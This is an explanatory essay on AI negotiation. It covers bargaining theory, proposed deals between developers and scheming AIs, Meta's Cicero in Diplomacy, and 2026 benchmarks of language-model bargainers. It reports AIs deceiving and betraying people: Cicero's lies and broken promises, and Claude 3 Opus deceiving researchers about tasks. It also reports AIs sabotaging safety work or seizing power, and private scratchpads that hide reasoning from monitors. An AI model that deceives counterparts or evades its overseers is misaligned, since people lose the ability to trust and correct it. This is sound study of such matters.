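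The theorem has limits. If the seller's valuation can only be $1 or $4 and the buyer's only $0 or $3, a fixed price of $2 completes every worthwhile trade. McAfee (2007) showed in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* that a fixed price can keep the loss to at most half of the possible gains whenever the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median valuation. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* cites a long line of work showing that trade also approaches full efficiency as the number of buyers and sellers grows. The case for inferring a counterpart's valuation to create value is therefore strongest when two parties can deal only with each other, as in a lawsuit or a pay dispute.

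### Why a good reader may not take everything

A seller gets the full benefit of a final offer only if the buyer believes it is final. Suppose she asks for $75 and the buyer refuses. She would conclude that his limit must be $60, and she would gain $20 by lowering her price to that. A buyer with a $90 limit who expects this will also refuse $75 and wait for the lower price.

The economist Ronald Coase applied this argument in 1972 to a monopolist selling a durable good. If she can revise her price often, buyers will expect cuts and wait for them, so her future prices will compete with her current one. The Coase conjecture is that, in the extreme case, her opening price falls almost to the lowest limit any buyer might have, which for the bicycle is $60. This depends on her being unable to commit to future prices. Gul, Sonnenschein and Wilson point out in *Foundation of Dynamic Monopoly and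 the Coase Conjecture* that a monopolist normally can't sign a contract guaranteeing that her future prices will stay above some level. Kim (2009) notes that if buyers were convinced the price would never change, they would accept a high price at once and she would earn the full monopoly profit.

A seller's reputation can keep the Coase conjecture from holding. Ausubel and Deneckere (1989), in *Reputation in Bargaining and Durable Goods Monopoly*, proved that even when a seller can revise her price almost continuously, any profit between zero and the full monopoly level is possible in equilibrium. So theory alone doesn't settle how much buyers gain by waiting. A shop with a reputation for never cutting prices is in a much better position to hold its price than someone selling one bicycle before moving house.

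The seller in these models lowers her price after a refusal because she doesn't know any individual buyer's limit. If she knew for certain that a buyer's limit was $90, she would learn nothing from his refusal and would have no such reason to lower her price. The Coase argument therefore protects buyers more against a seller who estimates their limits well than against one who knows them exactly. Against a seller who knows his limit, a buyer needs some power of his own, such as the ability to make a counteroffer and stick to it. Schelling's argument about known limits implies that the buyer doesn't have to pay $90 just because the seller knows he would.

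A buyer has more of that power when he deals with the shop repeatedly. Suppose he comes back every year for a service that is worth $50 to him and costs the shop $20 to provide. If the shop charges $48, he gains only $2 a year, so skipping a year in protest loses him $2 and the shop $28. If he skipped every other year, the shop would average $14 a year from him. It would make $15 a year by charging $35 if that kept him coming every year. A one-time customer can't make this threat, because he won't be back to carry it out.

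People also turn down offers they find unfair, even when it costs them money. The standard evidence comes from the ultimatum game, which Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze introduced in 1982. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. Someone who cared only about money would accept any positive amount. In the many experiments since, proposers have typically offered 40 to 50% of the money, and responders have refused offers of 20% or less about half the time.

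A price of $85 for the bicycle leaves a $90 buyer with $5 of the $50 surplus, or 10%. Suppose half of such buyers would refuse $85 out of resentment, and only a tenth would refuse $75. The seller's expected gain would be $22.50 at $85 and $31.50 at $75, so even a seller who knew the buyer valued the bicycle at $90 should ask for $75. Strictly speaking, the resentful buyer's limit is below $85 when he thinks the seller is greedy. A counterpart model would need to predict that as well, and a seller could use one that did to find the most lopsided split each person would tolerate.

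This protection also depends on the buyer noticing that the split is unfair. Players in an ultimatum game usually know how much money there is to divide. The bicycle buyer doesn't know that the seller would take $40, so he may think $85 is a reasonable price. The employees in Anthropic's *Project Deal* similarly didn't seem to notice when they got worse deals. If the seller reads the buyer well and keeps her own costs secret, his sense of fairness protects him less than the laboratory results suggest.

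### When an AI bargains for itself

The AI negotiators discussed so far work for a buyer or a seller. Some writers on AI safety consider a different case, in which an AI's goals conflict with its developer's and the developer offers it a deal. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* describes deals in which the AI would reveal that its goals differ, stop sabotaging safety research or point out security holes. In exchange, the developer would donate money to a foundation that represents the AI's interests, with most of it paid only after people could check that the AI had kept its word.

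The concepts of limits and outside options also apply to deals between developers and AIs. The developer's limit depends on how much the AI can do to reduce the danger from later systems, and on whether another AI would do it instead. The AI's limit depends on what it wants and how well it could get it without a deal, for instance by seizing power or helping a successor that shares its goals. Redwood Research focuses on AIs with no more than about a 1% chance of coming out of the transition with significant control, because their outside options are poor and they should settle for less. Even then, a bargaining zone may not exist, and *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* puts the chance of a large and clearly recognisable one below 80%. One reason is that an AI that doubts it will get what it was promised has to ask for more to cover the risk, which can use up the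 whole surplus.

In this kind of negotiation, the human side can learn about its counterpart in ways a bicycle seller can't. It may be able to read the AI's written reasoning while the AI considers the offer. It can also restart a failed negotiation with an advantage, because, as Redwood Research points out, the people remember what they learned while the AI by default forgets that the negotiation took place. The human side can also experiment on copies of the AI. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, note that identical copies would provide large datasets for predicting an AI's behavior, and that experiments on them could find psychological weaknesses they all share. The same method could presumably find the lowest offer an AI would accept. A developer could offer a little more to each fresh copy until one accepted, then make that offer to the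 copy it wanted a deal with.

Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* describes a small experiment in which Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of Anthropic tested whether Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model from 2024, would stop deceiving them about tasks it objected to if they gave it a way to object openly. In some versions, they also offered to donate up to $4,000 to causes of its choice. Claude took the deal more than 75% of the time, and the researchers paid the $4,000. But the money made no more difference than an offer to take the model's objections to Fish, who leads Anthropic's work on model welfare. If Claude had a limit in any meaningful sense, the researchers had offered more than it required, which they could find out by running the test with and without the money.

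The AI can also have the advantage over its developer. It may know what it wants, what it can do and whether it has been sabotaging its work, and the developer may be unable to verify any of this. Bostrom and Shulman suggest, very tentatively, that powerful AIs might find people easy to persuade, and that an AI could conceivably build a detailed and accurate model of someone's inner thoughts and personality from readily observable public behaviour. Today's digital twins are only modestly accurate, which gives no reason to think that building such a model would be easy.

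Either kind of advantage can prevent a deal. An AI that expects the developer to use its admissions against it has a reason to say nothing. Developers also often put models in invented situations to see how they behave. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* describes AIs as being in "a very vulnerable epistemic position", because people control so much of what they remember and perceive. This makes it hard for an AI to tell a real offer from a test.

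Some of the proposed remedies would have the party that is better at reading the other give up part of its advantage. *Being honest with AIs* suggests that a developer choose a string of text and never lie to a model when that string is present. The essay on barriers to trading suggests a private scratchpad, where the AI could work out whether an offer is worth taking without the developer reading along. It also suggests telling every model, including those with nothing to hide, to negotiate as if its goals conflicted with the developer's, so that negotiating would not reveal a real conflict. But developers catch dangerous behaviour partly by reading a model's reasoning, so hiding that reasoning would protect the AI in a negotiation while making it riskier for everyone else.

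A deal that both sides accept could still divide resources badly. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) consider weighting each party's interests by its bargaining power, but object that this comes "perilously close" to saying that might makes right and gives no guidance to people who want to help the vulnerable whether or not they can bargain. The compromise they find attractive relies on the two sides wanting different amounts. If digital minds with an enormous capacity for well-being received 99.99% of all future resources and humans received 0.01%, the outcome could be almost ideal for the digital minds and, given how rich such a future would be, at least 90% as good for humans as having everything. To find such a split, each side would have to learn what the other values, which is less threatening to reveal than the worst terms it would accept.

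## Cicero: predicting human players while talking to them

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players, each in charge of a European power, compete for 34 supply centres. An attack on a defended region fails unless the attacker has more support than the defender, and the supporting units can belong to other players. So before each turn, the players negotiate in private, two at a time. They then submit their orders simultaneously, and the rules don't require them to keep their promises. Each player therefore has to estimate what the others would agree to and whether they would go through with it.

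*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) presented Cicero, an agent that Meta built to play the game with people. Cicero predicts what the other players will do, chooses a move for itself and one to propose to its counterpart, and then writes a message that fits both.

### Predicting moves from the board and the conversation

Cicero's predictions start with a model trained to imitate people. Its training data came from a website where people play Diplomacy, and included 40,408 games with almost 13 million messages. The model assigns a probability to each set of orders a player might submit, based on the state of the board, the recent moves and a conversation.

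An agent that chooses its moves only by imitating human players is easy to exploit, because other players can influence its moves by thanking it for agreements it never made. *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022) gives an example in which the model put a 94% probability on England sending an army to Norway. After Russia thanked England for agreeing to send the army to Belgium, which England had never agreed to do, the model put 85% on Belgium. In human games, people mostly send such thanks after a real agreement, so the model treated the message as evidence of one.

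Cicero therefore adjusts the imitation model's predictions with a planning algorithm called piKL, which also considers what each player stands to gain:

probability of a move ∝ (human-likelihood of the move) × exp(value of the move / λ)

The human-likelihood of a move is the probability the imitation model gives it, and its value is the share of the final score the player can expect from it, given what the others will probably do. Like the bicycle seller's use of Bayes' rule, the calculation multiplies a starting probability by a factor and rescales the results, but here the factor depends on the player's interests instead of on new evidence.

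λ (lambda) sets how far a player's interests can shift the prediction from ordinary human play. Suppose England has promised to support France, and the imitation model gives an 80% chance that England will do so and a 20% chance that it will attack France. Attacking would raise England's expected score by 5 percentage points.

| λ | Factor favouring the attack | Predicted chance of attack |
|---|---|---|
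| 0.3 | 1.2 | 23% |
| 0.03 | 5.3 | 57% |
| 0.001 | More than a billion billion | Almost 100% |

As λ shrinks, the prediction moves from what people usually do after such a conversation toward what a purely self-interested player would do. Because it is uncertain which λ fits a given opponent, Cicero mixes predictions from six values between 0.001 and 0.3, which it adjusts to the situation. It also repeats the calculation many times, because each player's best move depends on what the others do.

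Conversations are private, so Cicero makes a separate prediction for each counterpart based on the messages the two have exchanged. In an example from Bakhtin and colleagues, Cicero, playing France, had proposed to end a fight with England, and its plan depended on England's reply. When England agreed, Cicero predicted an 85% chance that England's fleet would retreat, and planned to withdraw its own. When England replied that it couldn't trust France, Cicero put the chance of an attack at about 90% and kept its armies on the coast. When England agreed but asked France to leave two territories undefended, Cicero planned to withdraw its fleet but keep its armies where they were. Cicero handles possible bluffs without a separate lie detector, by considering whether the other player would benefit from doing something other than what they said.

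Cicero then chooses its own move, the one with the highest expected score against these predictions after adding a small bonus for moves that fit the conversation. For example, given what Cicero has said, a human in its place might be ten times less likely to make one move than another. Cicero will still prefer the less likely move if it raises its expected score by more than about 0.7 percentage points.

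### Choosing what to propose

Before writing a message, Cicero chooses an "intent", a planned move for itself and one for the recipient. Choosing the recipient's move is the step closest to tailoring an offer. Cicero considers only moves that are at least a tenth as likely as the most likely one, both in its prediction of what the recipient will do and in a model of what people would discuss at that point in the conversation. From these, it picks the move that is best for Cicero.

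In the following invented example, Cicero plays France and writes to England, and all four moves pass the second test.

| England's move | Predicted probability | France's expected score |
|---|---|---|
| Stay put | 60% | 20% |
| Support France into Belgium | 30% | 24% |
| Leave the English Channel | 9% | 26% |
| Abandon London | 1% | 35% |

The cut-off is 6%, a tenth of the highest probability, so Cicero would not ask England to abandon London. Of the remaining moves, it would ask England to leave the Channel, because that is worth the most to France.

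The bicycle seller's rule would give a different answer. Multiplying France's gain over "stay put" by each move's probability gives 1.2 points for Belgium and about 0.5 for the Channel, so a negotiator with only one chance to ask should ask for Belgium. Cicero can ask for more because a refusal doesn't end the conversation. Cicero updates its intent whenever it sends or receives a message, so it can then propose something else.

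This is still a gentler kind of tailoring than finding the highest price a buyer will pay. Some moves pass the cut-off because they benefit the recipient, so Cicero can propose a trade the other player had missed. In one test game, it persuaded the person playing Turkey to give up a claim to Tunis by pointing out that Turkey could take other territory instead.

### Writing the message and filtering it

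A language model with 2.7 billion parameters, small by today's standards, turns the intent into a message. To train it, Bakhtin and colleagues had to label millions of human messages with the moves they referred to. They removed the 5% of turns that looked most dishonest, then trained a second model to infer the moves from the conversation. The moves people went on to make would have been unreliable labels, since people lie and change their minds. Experts who checked Cicero's unfiltered messages in 126 situations judged 93% of them consistent with its plan.

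Several filters then remove bad messages. Sixteen classifiers check for nonsense, and another filter checks for messages that contradict the intent. For a third filter, Cicero drafts eight messages, uses the counterpart model again to predict how the recipient would respond to each, and estimates its own expected score in each case. If the estimates differ enough, it drops the three worst drafts and picks one of the others at random.

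Bakhtin and colleagues added this third filter mainly to stop Cicero from giving away its plans, for example by telling a player which territory it was about to attack. Cicero's model of the other players influences what it proposes much more than how it phrases the proposal, and Cicero does not search for the most persuasive wording.

### What the league results show

Between August and October 2022, Cicero played 40 games in an online league and sent 5,277 messages. It averaged 25.8% of the score, more than double the 12.4% average of its 82 human opponents. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game, and second among the 19 who had played at least five.

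The comparison with the opponents' average makes the gap look a little larger than it is, because the seven scores in a game add up to 100% and whatever Cicero gains, the others lose. An equal share would be 14.3%, and Cicero got about 1.8 times that. "Human-level" is a fair description because Cicero did about as well as the league's strong players, though one person did better, averaging 35% over 11 games. The league allowed only five minutes for negotiation, and Bakhtin and colleagues suspect that this time pressure helped Cicero's mistakes pass as human ones.

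A high score doesn't show that Cicero understood the people it played against, since good tactics could also produce one. Cicero predicted their moves, not their thoughts or feelings. Meta (2022) announced that Cicero could work out that it would need a certain player later in the game and plan how to win that person's favour. According to the scientific paper, however, Cicero considered dialogue only in terms of the current turn's moves and did not model how its messages would affect a relationship over the rest of the game.

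Conversation helped Cicero coordinate with people. In an average league game, it took part in 2.6 moves in which one player successfully coordinated support with another. It would have taken part in about 2.1 if it had kept to the orders it planned before each turn's conversation. Human players averaged 3.5.

A good result in games between bots can be misleading. Cicero scored 32% against six agents that only imitated human play, and 13.7% when it sent no messages. Its score rose to 50.4% when it sent about four times as many messages, but it did just as well when those messages had no intent behind them, so their content hardly mattered. According to the *Supplementary Materials*, the imitators had learned that people who exchange many friendly messages tend to be allies, and Cicero benefited from that mistake. Against six copies of Cicero, sending more messages made almost no difference.

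### The dispute over honesty

Bakhtin and colleagues describe Cicero as "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners" because it is designed so that each message reflects the move it plans to make at the time of writing. In *AI Deception* (2023), Park, Goldstein and colleagues reviewed transcripts of its games and concluded that Cicero was "an expert liar".

These descriptions conflict less than they seem to, because Cicero can be honest when it writes a message and still betray the recipient later. Suppose the bicycle seller sincerely promises to hold the bicycle until five o'clock, but sells it at two when someone offers her more. She broke her promise, but she didn't lie when she made it. Cicero can do the same because it recalculates its plan after every message and acts on the latest version. Nothing requires it to keep an earlier promise or to warn the other player that its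 plan has changed.

The value filter makes Cicero less likely to warn a player it plans to attack. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked on Cicero, describes this in an account collected in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026). When Cicero had decided to attack a player, its draft messages were honest about the plan. The filter rejected all of them because sending them would hurt Cicero, so Cicero sent nothing. The victim received no false message but kept believing what Cicero had said earlier.

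Some of the broken promises that Park and colleagues found could have happened this way. As France, Cicero agreed with England to keep an area free of military units, but soon proposed to Germany that they attack England. As Austria, it attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement. When the person playing Russia asked why, Cicero replied that it had expected Russia to attack first. That may not have been the real reason. A language model wrote the reply, and Cicero's builders acknowledge that this model had little ability to explain complicated moves.

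The case for Cicero's honesty is weaker for long-term promises. Cicero's own planning chose only the current turn's move in an intent, while the moves for later turns came from a model of what people would likely plan. A promise about next year could therefore sound sincere without reflecting any decision Cicero had made.

A change of plan doesn't excuse the worst example that Park and colleagues found, because Cicero planned the attack before it promised England help. Playing France, it agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then falsely assured England that it would help defend England if anyone invaded there. Once England believed this, Cicero told Germany that they could go ahead. The filter for contradictions may have missed the promise, since in a test on 1,013 messages it caught only about two thirds of those that contradicted the plan. Or the promise may not have counted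 as a contradiction, because an intent lists planned moves, and an offer to help if someone else attacks isn't one.

Cicero also made false statements that had nothing to do with its plans. After a technical failure took it offline for ten minutes, a player asked where it had been, and it answered that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. The language model tended to invent a personal life because people chat about theirs during games. Its builders knew this and had blocked about 100 words and phrases to reduce it. Zijlstra describes a falsehood that was more useful to Cicero. After making a move that an ally would dislike, Cicero would often apologise for not having seen the ally's message in time. It had probably learned this from people who apologise after a silence. The ally would often forgive the move and keep cooperating.

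Making messages match plans also doesn't prevent misleading actions. Zijlstra played against Diplodocus, Meta's agent for a version of the game without conversation. Diplodocus moved into one of his important territories, then repeatedly supported his units for no tactical purpose. He took this support as an offer of alliance, began to cooperate, and left himself slightly exposed. Diplodocus then launched a crippling attack.

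Meta's researchers also misled the players, in a limited way. The website told its users that it took part in AI research, but the researchers didn't tell the league players that they were facing an AI in those games. The researchers revealed this afterwards and asked for consent to publish the conversations. They had withheld it because people treat bots differently, and in earlier experiments some players had tried to identify the AI to attack it.

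Players expect betrayal in this game, so Cicero's behavior can't show how a similar agent would behave in a sale. Park and colleagues also selected their examples from transcripts, so the examples don't show how often Cicero misled people.

### Separating strategy from persuasion

For *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues ran 24 games in which two to four people played and copies of Cicero filled the other seats, and collected 27,665 messages. Unlike the league players, these people knew that an AI was present. They entered their planned moves before each negotiation, labelled their own lies, and marked the messages they suspected were lies.

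Cicero won 20 of the 24 games. It held 99 of the 168 seats, so it would have won about 14 games if every seat were equally likely to win. It also did better than people who played the same countries. As Austria, it finished with an average of 7.9 supply centres, compared with 1.0 for people. The gap was only 4.1 to 3.9 for Italy, which Wongkamjan and colleagues attribute to Italy's greater need for careful coordination.

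Researchers measured persuasion by counting the times a player suggested a move that the recipient had not planned but then made.

| Sender and recipient | Successful persuasion attempts | Messages with a broken commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Human to human | 21.1% | 1.5% |
| Cicero to human | 10.9% | 0.76% |
| Human to Cicero | 8.6% | 1.2% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 7.0% | 0.57% |

Cicero persuaded people about half as often as other people did, but won most of the games. Its strength therefore seems to have come mainly from tactics. A separate set of 180 games between copies of Cicero supports this. Copies that could exchange meaningful messages gained at most 0.2 more supply centres than copies that sent random ones, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. By comparison, playing France instead of Russia added 2.8 centres.

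Another possible explanation for the persuasion result is that players ignored good suggestions because they came from a machine. Players got better at spotting Cicero as a game went on and could identify it fairly reliably by the end. They also lied in about 5% of their messages to Cicero, compared with about 2% of their messages to each other. An agent that people took for a human, as they did in the league, might have been more persuasive.

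People suspected Cicero of lying in 14.4% of its messages, twice the rate for human messages, although an automatic detector flagged fewer broken commitments by Cicero than by humans. The comparison of broken commitments favours Cicero more than it should. The detector looked for specific moves that a player had promised and not made, and about half of the cases it flagged were false alarms. It could not detect a broken alliance, the kind of betrayal that Park and colleagues complained about most.

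Players were also poor at recognising lies. They told each other 45 deliberate ones, and the recipients identified five.

### Language models in Diplomacy since Cicero

Cicero needed special training and planning software, but by 2025 general-purpose language models could play full games of Diplomacy without either. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) gave each model a written description of the board and had it play France against six copies of a small model called Devstral. Larger models generally scored higher, and OpenAI's o3 scored highest. The models didn't play against people or Cicero, so the results can't show whether they would beat them.

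Negotiation did not always help the stronger models. o3 clearly outscored Kimi K2, a Chinese model, when they played without conversation, but the two were about equal when they could talk. Duffy and colleagues suggest that o3's good relationships may have made it reluctant to take territory from its allies. *SPIN-Bench* (2025) also reports that o1, an earlier OpenAI model, finished with far fewer supply centres when it could negotiate, so a strong planner can evidently do worse when it also has to manage several conversations.

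The general-purpose models often broke their word. Duffy and colleagues used GPT-4o to identify promises and check them against the next set of orders. Average rates of broken promises ranged from 35.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 51.2% for Kimi K2. These rates can't be compared with Cicero's 0.76%, which is a share of all messages, including the majority that contained no promise. Incompetence may also explain some of the failures. The models broke 66 to 76% of their promises to support another player's units, but they often got support orders wrong anyway. They broke only 10 to 30% of their promises to stay out of someone's way, which are easier to keep.

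SPIN-Bench compared models' messages with their stated objectives and found that over 98% matched, while Duffy and colleagues compared promises with moves. These results can differ without conflicting, because a model can describe its aims accurately and then fail to act on them, much as Cicero could make a promise that matched its plan at the time and break it a few minutes later.

Li, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, examined which kinds of talk are associated with success among human players. Players who discussed specific moves tended to gain more supply centres (a correlation of 0.24), as did those who built rapport (0.20). All eight tactics correlated positively with success, perhaps partly because players in strong positions have more to discuss. The language models tested used a different mix of tactics from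 people. Training them on human games brought their mix closer to the human one, but this doesn't show that they predict people any better.

The predictions Cicero uses to decide what it can ask of a player can also help that player judge what others propose. *Should I Trust You?* (2025) uses them to look for deceptive proposals. If a player promises one move and Cicero predicts another, the mismatch is a possible warning sign.

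## How well language models read a counterpart and use what they read

Cicero's predictions influenced its moves because its builders connected the two with a planning algorithm. A language-model bargainer usually lacks that connection. It reads the conversation, may reason for a while, and writes an offer that may not follow from what it has concluded about the other side. Suppose the bicycle seller correctly works out that the buyer's limit is probably $75 or more, then asks for $60 because the buyer seems nice. Her model of the buyer is accurate, but she has gained nothing from it. Several tests from 2026 suggest that language models often make the same mistake, reading a counterpart accurately and then not using what they read.

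### A counterpart with a known limit

Testers can score a model's estimate of its counterpart only if they know the right answer. For TERMS-Bench, published in May 2026, Zhang and colleagues therefore made the counterpart a computer program. Before each price negotiation, the program randomly draws a price limit, a level of urgency and a stance. It never accepts a price beyond its limit, and it is more likely to accept one within the limit if the offer is generous, the program's urgency is high, or the deadline is near. When it doesn't accept, it usually moves its own price part of the way towards its limit, with some random variation. GPT-5.2 writes the message for each decision but can't change the decision.

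A counterpart that bargains this way gradually reveals its limit. Suppose the bicycle buyer starts at $50 and always moves 20% of the remaining distance to his $90 limit. His first three offers are $50, $58 and $64.40. Each increase is four fifths of the one before, so a seller who notices the pattern can add up the remaining increases and see that the offers approach $90. The program's offers also give clues to its limit, but they are harder to read because the fraction it moves depends on its urgency, its stance and how much the other side has just conceded.

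Zhang and colleagues tested 13 language models and three fixed rules that did not depend on the counterpart. Under these rules, each offer moved 1%, 10% or 30% of the remaining distance to the negotiator's own limit. Each model took part in 1,800 negotiations, half as the buyer and half as the seller. In a third of these negotiations, no price could satisfy both sides. The table shows some of the results.

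| Negotiator | Surplus share | Percentage of the reference policy's surplus | Belief error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.694 | 76.3% | 0.222 |
| GLM-5.1 | 0.686 | 76.8% | 0.218 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.660 | 72.9% | 0.229 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.639 | 69.5% | 0.271 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.606 | 66.6% | 0.228 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.601 | 65.9% | 0.212 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.189 | 22.2% | 0.251 |
| Fixed rule, 30% | 0.387 | 42.7% | |

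The surplus share covers only negotiations in which a deal was possible, and a missed deal counts as zero. Zhang and colleagues got the reference policy by working out the best way to bargain with this particular program, using full knowledge of its rules. It shows what a negotiator could have won from the program, which may differ from what one could win from a person. Belief error averages the model's errors about the limit, urgency and stance, so lower is better.

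All the models except GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, reached agreement in at least 95% of the negotiations where a deal was possible, and the models almost never agreed to a deal when none was possible. They differed much more in the prices they got. Claude Opus 4.6 took the largest share of the surplus. ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro closed slightly more deals than Claude but took a share of 0.522.

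The models with the best estimates did not reliably get the best prices. Grok 4.20 had the lowest belief error but finished in the lower half for surplus, while Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest error and finished fifth. Across the 13 models, belief error and surplus share correlate at only about −0.3, which is too weak to mean much with so few models.

The models' estimates also failed to improve with more evidence, and every frontier model's belief error stayed flat or rose over ten rounds. This result may overstate the problem. Errors about stance made up the largest part of the score, and a seller who misjudges whether a buyer is conciliatory or aggressive may still have a fair idea of the buyer's limit. Easy negotiations also tend to end early, so the later rounds may contain more of the hard cases. Even so, after ten rounds of offers, the models should have learned a good deal about a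 program that moves steadily towards its limit.

All 13 models took less surplus against versions of the program whose messages had a tone that reflected its stance than against otherwise similar versions whose messages revealed little. The loss ranged from 0.009 for GPT-5.4 to 0.063 for Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20, and for nine models it was too large to attribute to chance. The program chose its price before its tone, so a model could have ignored the tone and lost nothing. Zhang and colleagues found that the models conceded too much to friendly counterparts and bargained erratically under pressure.

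The loss may be smaller in real markets. Zhang and colleagues retested 11 of the models using price histories for 831 Amazon products, and the effect of tone shrank for all of them, probably because a product's usual price was a more reliable guide than the other side's mood. The ranking of the models hardly changed.

The best models available at the end of 2026 are newer than any in these results. Their performance is hard to predict because newer versions did not always take more surplus than their predecessors. GPT-5.5 took more than GPT-5.4 (0.531), but Claude Opus 4.7 took less than Claude Opus 4.6.

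### What a perfect estimate was worth

A model may get a poor price because it misread the counterpart, or because it read the counterpart well but made a bad offer. To separate these explanations, Zhang and colleagues reran negotiations with better information for the models. They gave the model the exact posterior each round in one version, and the counterpart's true limit, urgency and stance in another.

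Suppose a model selling bicycles gains $25 on average with its own estimates, $26 with the exact posterior and $33 when given the truth, while the reference policy gains $35. The model's $10 shortfall has three parts. The inference gap is $1, which better use of the evidence would have closed. The uncertainty gap is $7, which closes only when the model is given the truth. The control gap is $2, which remains because the model bargains imperfectly even then.

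| Model | Inference | Uncertainty | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 18% | 53% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1% | 130% | −31% |
| Grok 4.20 | 18% | 82% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | −6% | 8% | 98% |

The negative figures arise because GPT-4o-mini did slightly worse with the exact posterior than without it, and Claude Opus 4.7 did better than the reference policy when it was given the truth. Beating the reference policy is possible because that policy considers only a simplified grid of possibilities.

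The exact posterior helped none of these models much, most likely because they couldn't use a list of probabilities well. The bicycle seller had to multiply each possible gain by its chance of acceptance to find that $75 was her best final price, and a model that skips this calculation benefits little from the right probabilities. The models' own estimates might also have been about as good as the evidence allowed, but that is hard to reconcile with belief errors that didn't fall over ten rounds.

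The stronger models did make good use of information they were certain of. A seller who knows that the buyer's limit is $90 can ask for $89 without calculating anything. If this carries over to bargaining with people, a buyer would lose more by accidentally revealing his budget than by giving a series of hints from which a perfect reasoner could work it out.

### Knowing what the buyer cares about

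*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, a Salesforce study also from May 2026, gave models accurate information of another kind and found that it didn't help them. Two copies of Qwen3-235B, an open model from Alibaba, negotiated the purchase of a car. They had to agree on ten terms, including price, delivery date, trade-in value, interior and warranty. Each side had its own randomly drawn priorities. The researchers gave a ranked list of the other side's priorities to the buyer, the seller, both or neither, and ran 100 negotiations for each arrangement. They scored the results on a scale where 0 is as good as walking away and 1 is a party's ideal contract.

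| Who knew the other side's priorities | Buyer's score | Seller's score | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

When only the seller knew the other side's priorities, the buyer's score rose by 0.069 and the seller's fell by 0.044. The buyer's gain is more than three times its standard error, so it is probably real, but the seller's loss is less than twice its standard error and could be chance. The information therefore probably helped the buyer, with no clear benefit to the seller who had it. When DeepSeek-R1 replaced Qwen, the buyer's score again rose, by 0.070, and the seller's fell by 0.016.

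Another language model read the sellers' private reasoning and found that they had understood the information. But they treated the list as a set of requests. When a seller moved its offer toward what it believed the buyer wanted, it usually gained nothing on its own main priorities in the same offer, and often conceded on those too.

This affected the final contracts. When the two sides wanted different car models, interiors, warranties or service packages, the buyer got its choice in 63 to 91% of cases, depending on the term. Sellers that gave up their preferred model or interior weren't compensated in the price. On average, it differed by less than $1,000 from the price when the buyer gave way. The final price mostly followed the opening price, which a negotiator can set without knowing anything about the other side.

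The researchers told informed sellers to use the buyer's critical items as leverage and to leave the buyer just enough to accept. But they also told every negotiator that "Making a deal is important!" and that they should not let the perfect be the enemy of the good. Some of the sellers' generosity may come from that advice, and a company that wanted a tougher seller would write different instructions.

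The researchers tried to fix the problem by making both sides plan a trade before every offer, naming one thing to give up and one to demand in return. When both sides knew each other's priorities, the share of negotiations that ended without a deal rose from 13% to 20%, and the contracts were no more efficient. In one negotiation, the buyer offered a 15% down payment in exchange for a $7,000 trade-in. The seller replied by offering accessories if the trade-in went back to $5,000. Both proposals were sensible trades, but the seller's removed the term the buyer had asked for.

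The sellers learned the buyer's priorities but not its limit, which may be why these results differ from those of TERMS-Bench. A seller can turn a limit almost directly into an asking price. Knowing that a buyer badly wants a luxury interior helps only if the seller holds the interior back, asks for something in return and remembers the bargain several turns later. The models in the car study could do the first of these steps in their reasoning but didn't follow through.

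Models show similar gaps in games that don't involve bargaining. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) tested open models from three families on repeated games, a simplified form of poker and a party game called The Chameleon. The models formed inaccurate beliefs about what they couldn't see, and failed to choose the best action given the beliefs they had. In *Instrumenting Failure* (2026), the moves of a Qwen and a Mistral model matched their stated beliefs only somewhat more often than chance, and those of an OLMo model matched no more often than chance. That study asked for each belief in a separate request after the move, so the stated beliefs may have played no part in choosing it.

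### Bold openings and who gets the surplus

A model can also do very well without any sign that it has read its counterpart. Bergemann and colleagues ran a tournament of 15,000 negotiations in which five models bargained over second-hand and Amazon goods. OpenAI's o3 came first in both roles, taking 77.0% of the surplus when it sold and 47.2% when it bought. As a seller, it opened at about three times its minimum price on average, while the other models opened at about twice theirs. With the bicycle seller's $40 minimum, it would ask for about $122, and the other models would ask for $79 to $86. It then came down by about 55% of the remaining distance to its minimum each round, so its second price for the bicycle would be about $77.

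Bergemann and colleagues describe o3's behavior as price discrimination because it charged different buyers different prices. It took 88.4% of the surplus from Gemini 2.5 Flash but only 67.7% from a copy of itself. But a seller can produce that pattern without estimating anyone's limit. If it starts very high and lowers its price on a schedule, buyers who give in early will pay more than those who hold out. The tournament did not measure the models' beliefs, so it can't show whether o3 was estimating buyers' limits or following a schedule.

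Older automated negotiators are a clearer case. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues, 2026) recounts how MiCRO, a strategy that has no opponent model and learns nothing during a negotiation, outperformed the strongest agents from four years of an international competition. It did this by exploiting regularities in the competition's rather simple negotiation problems. Many of the agents it beat had opponent models, so modeling the other side had not helped much in those problems.

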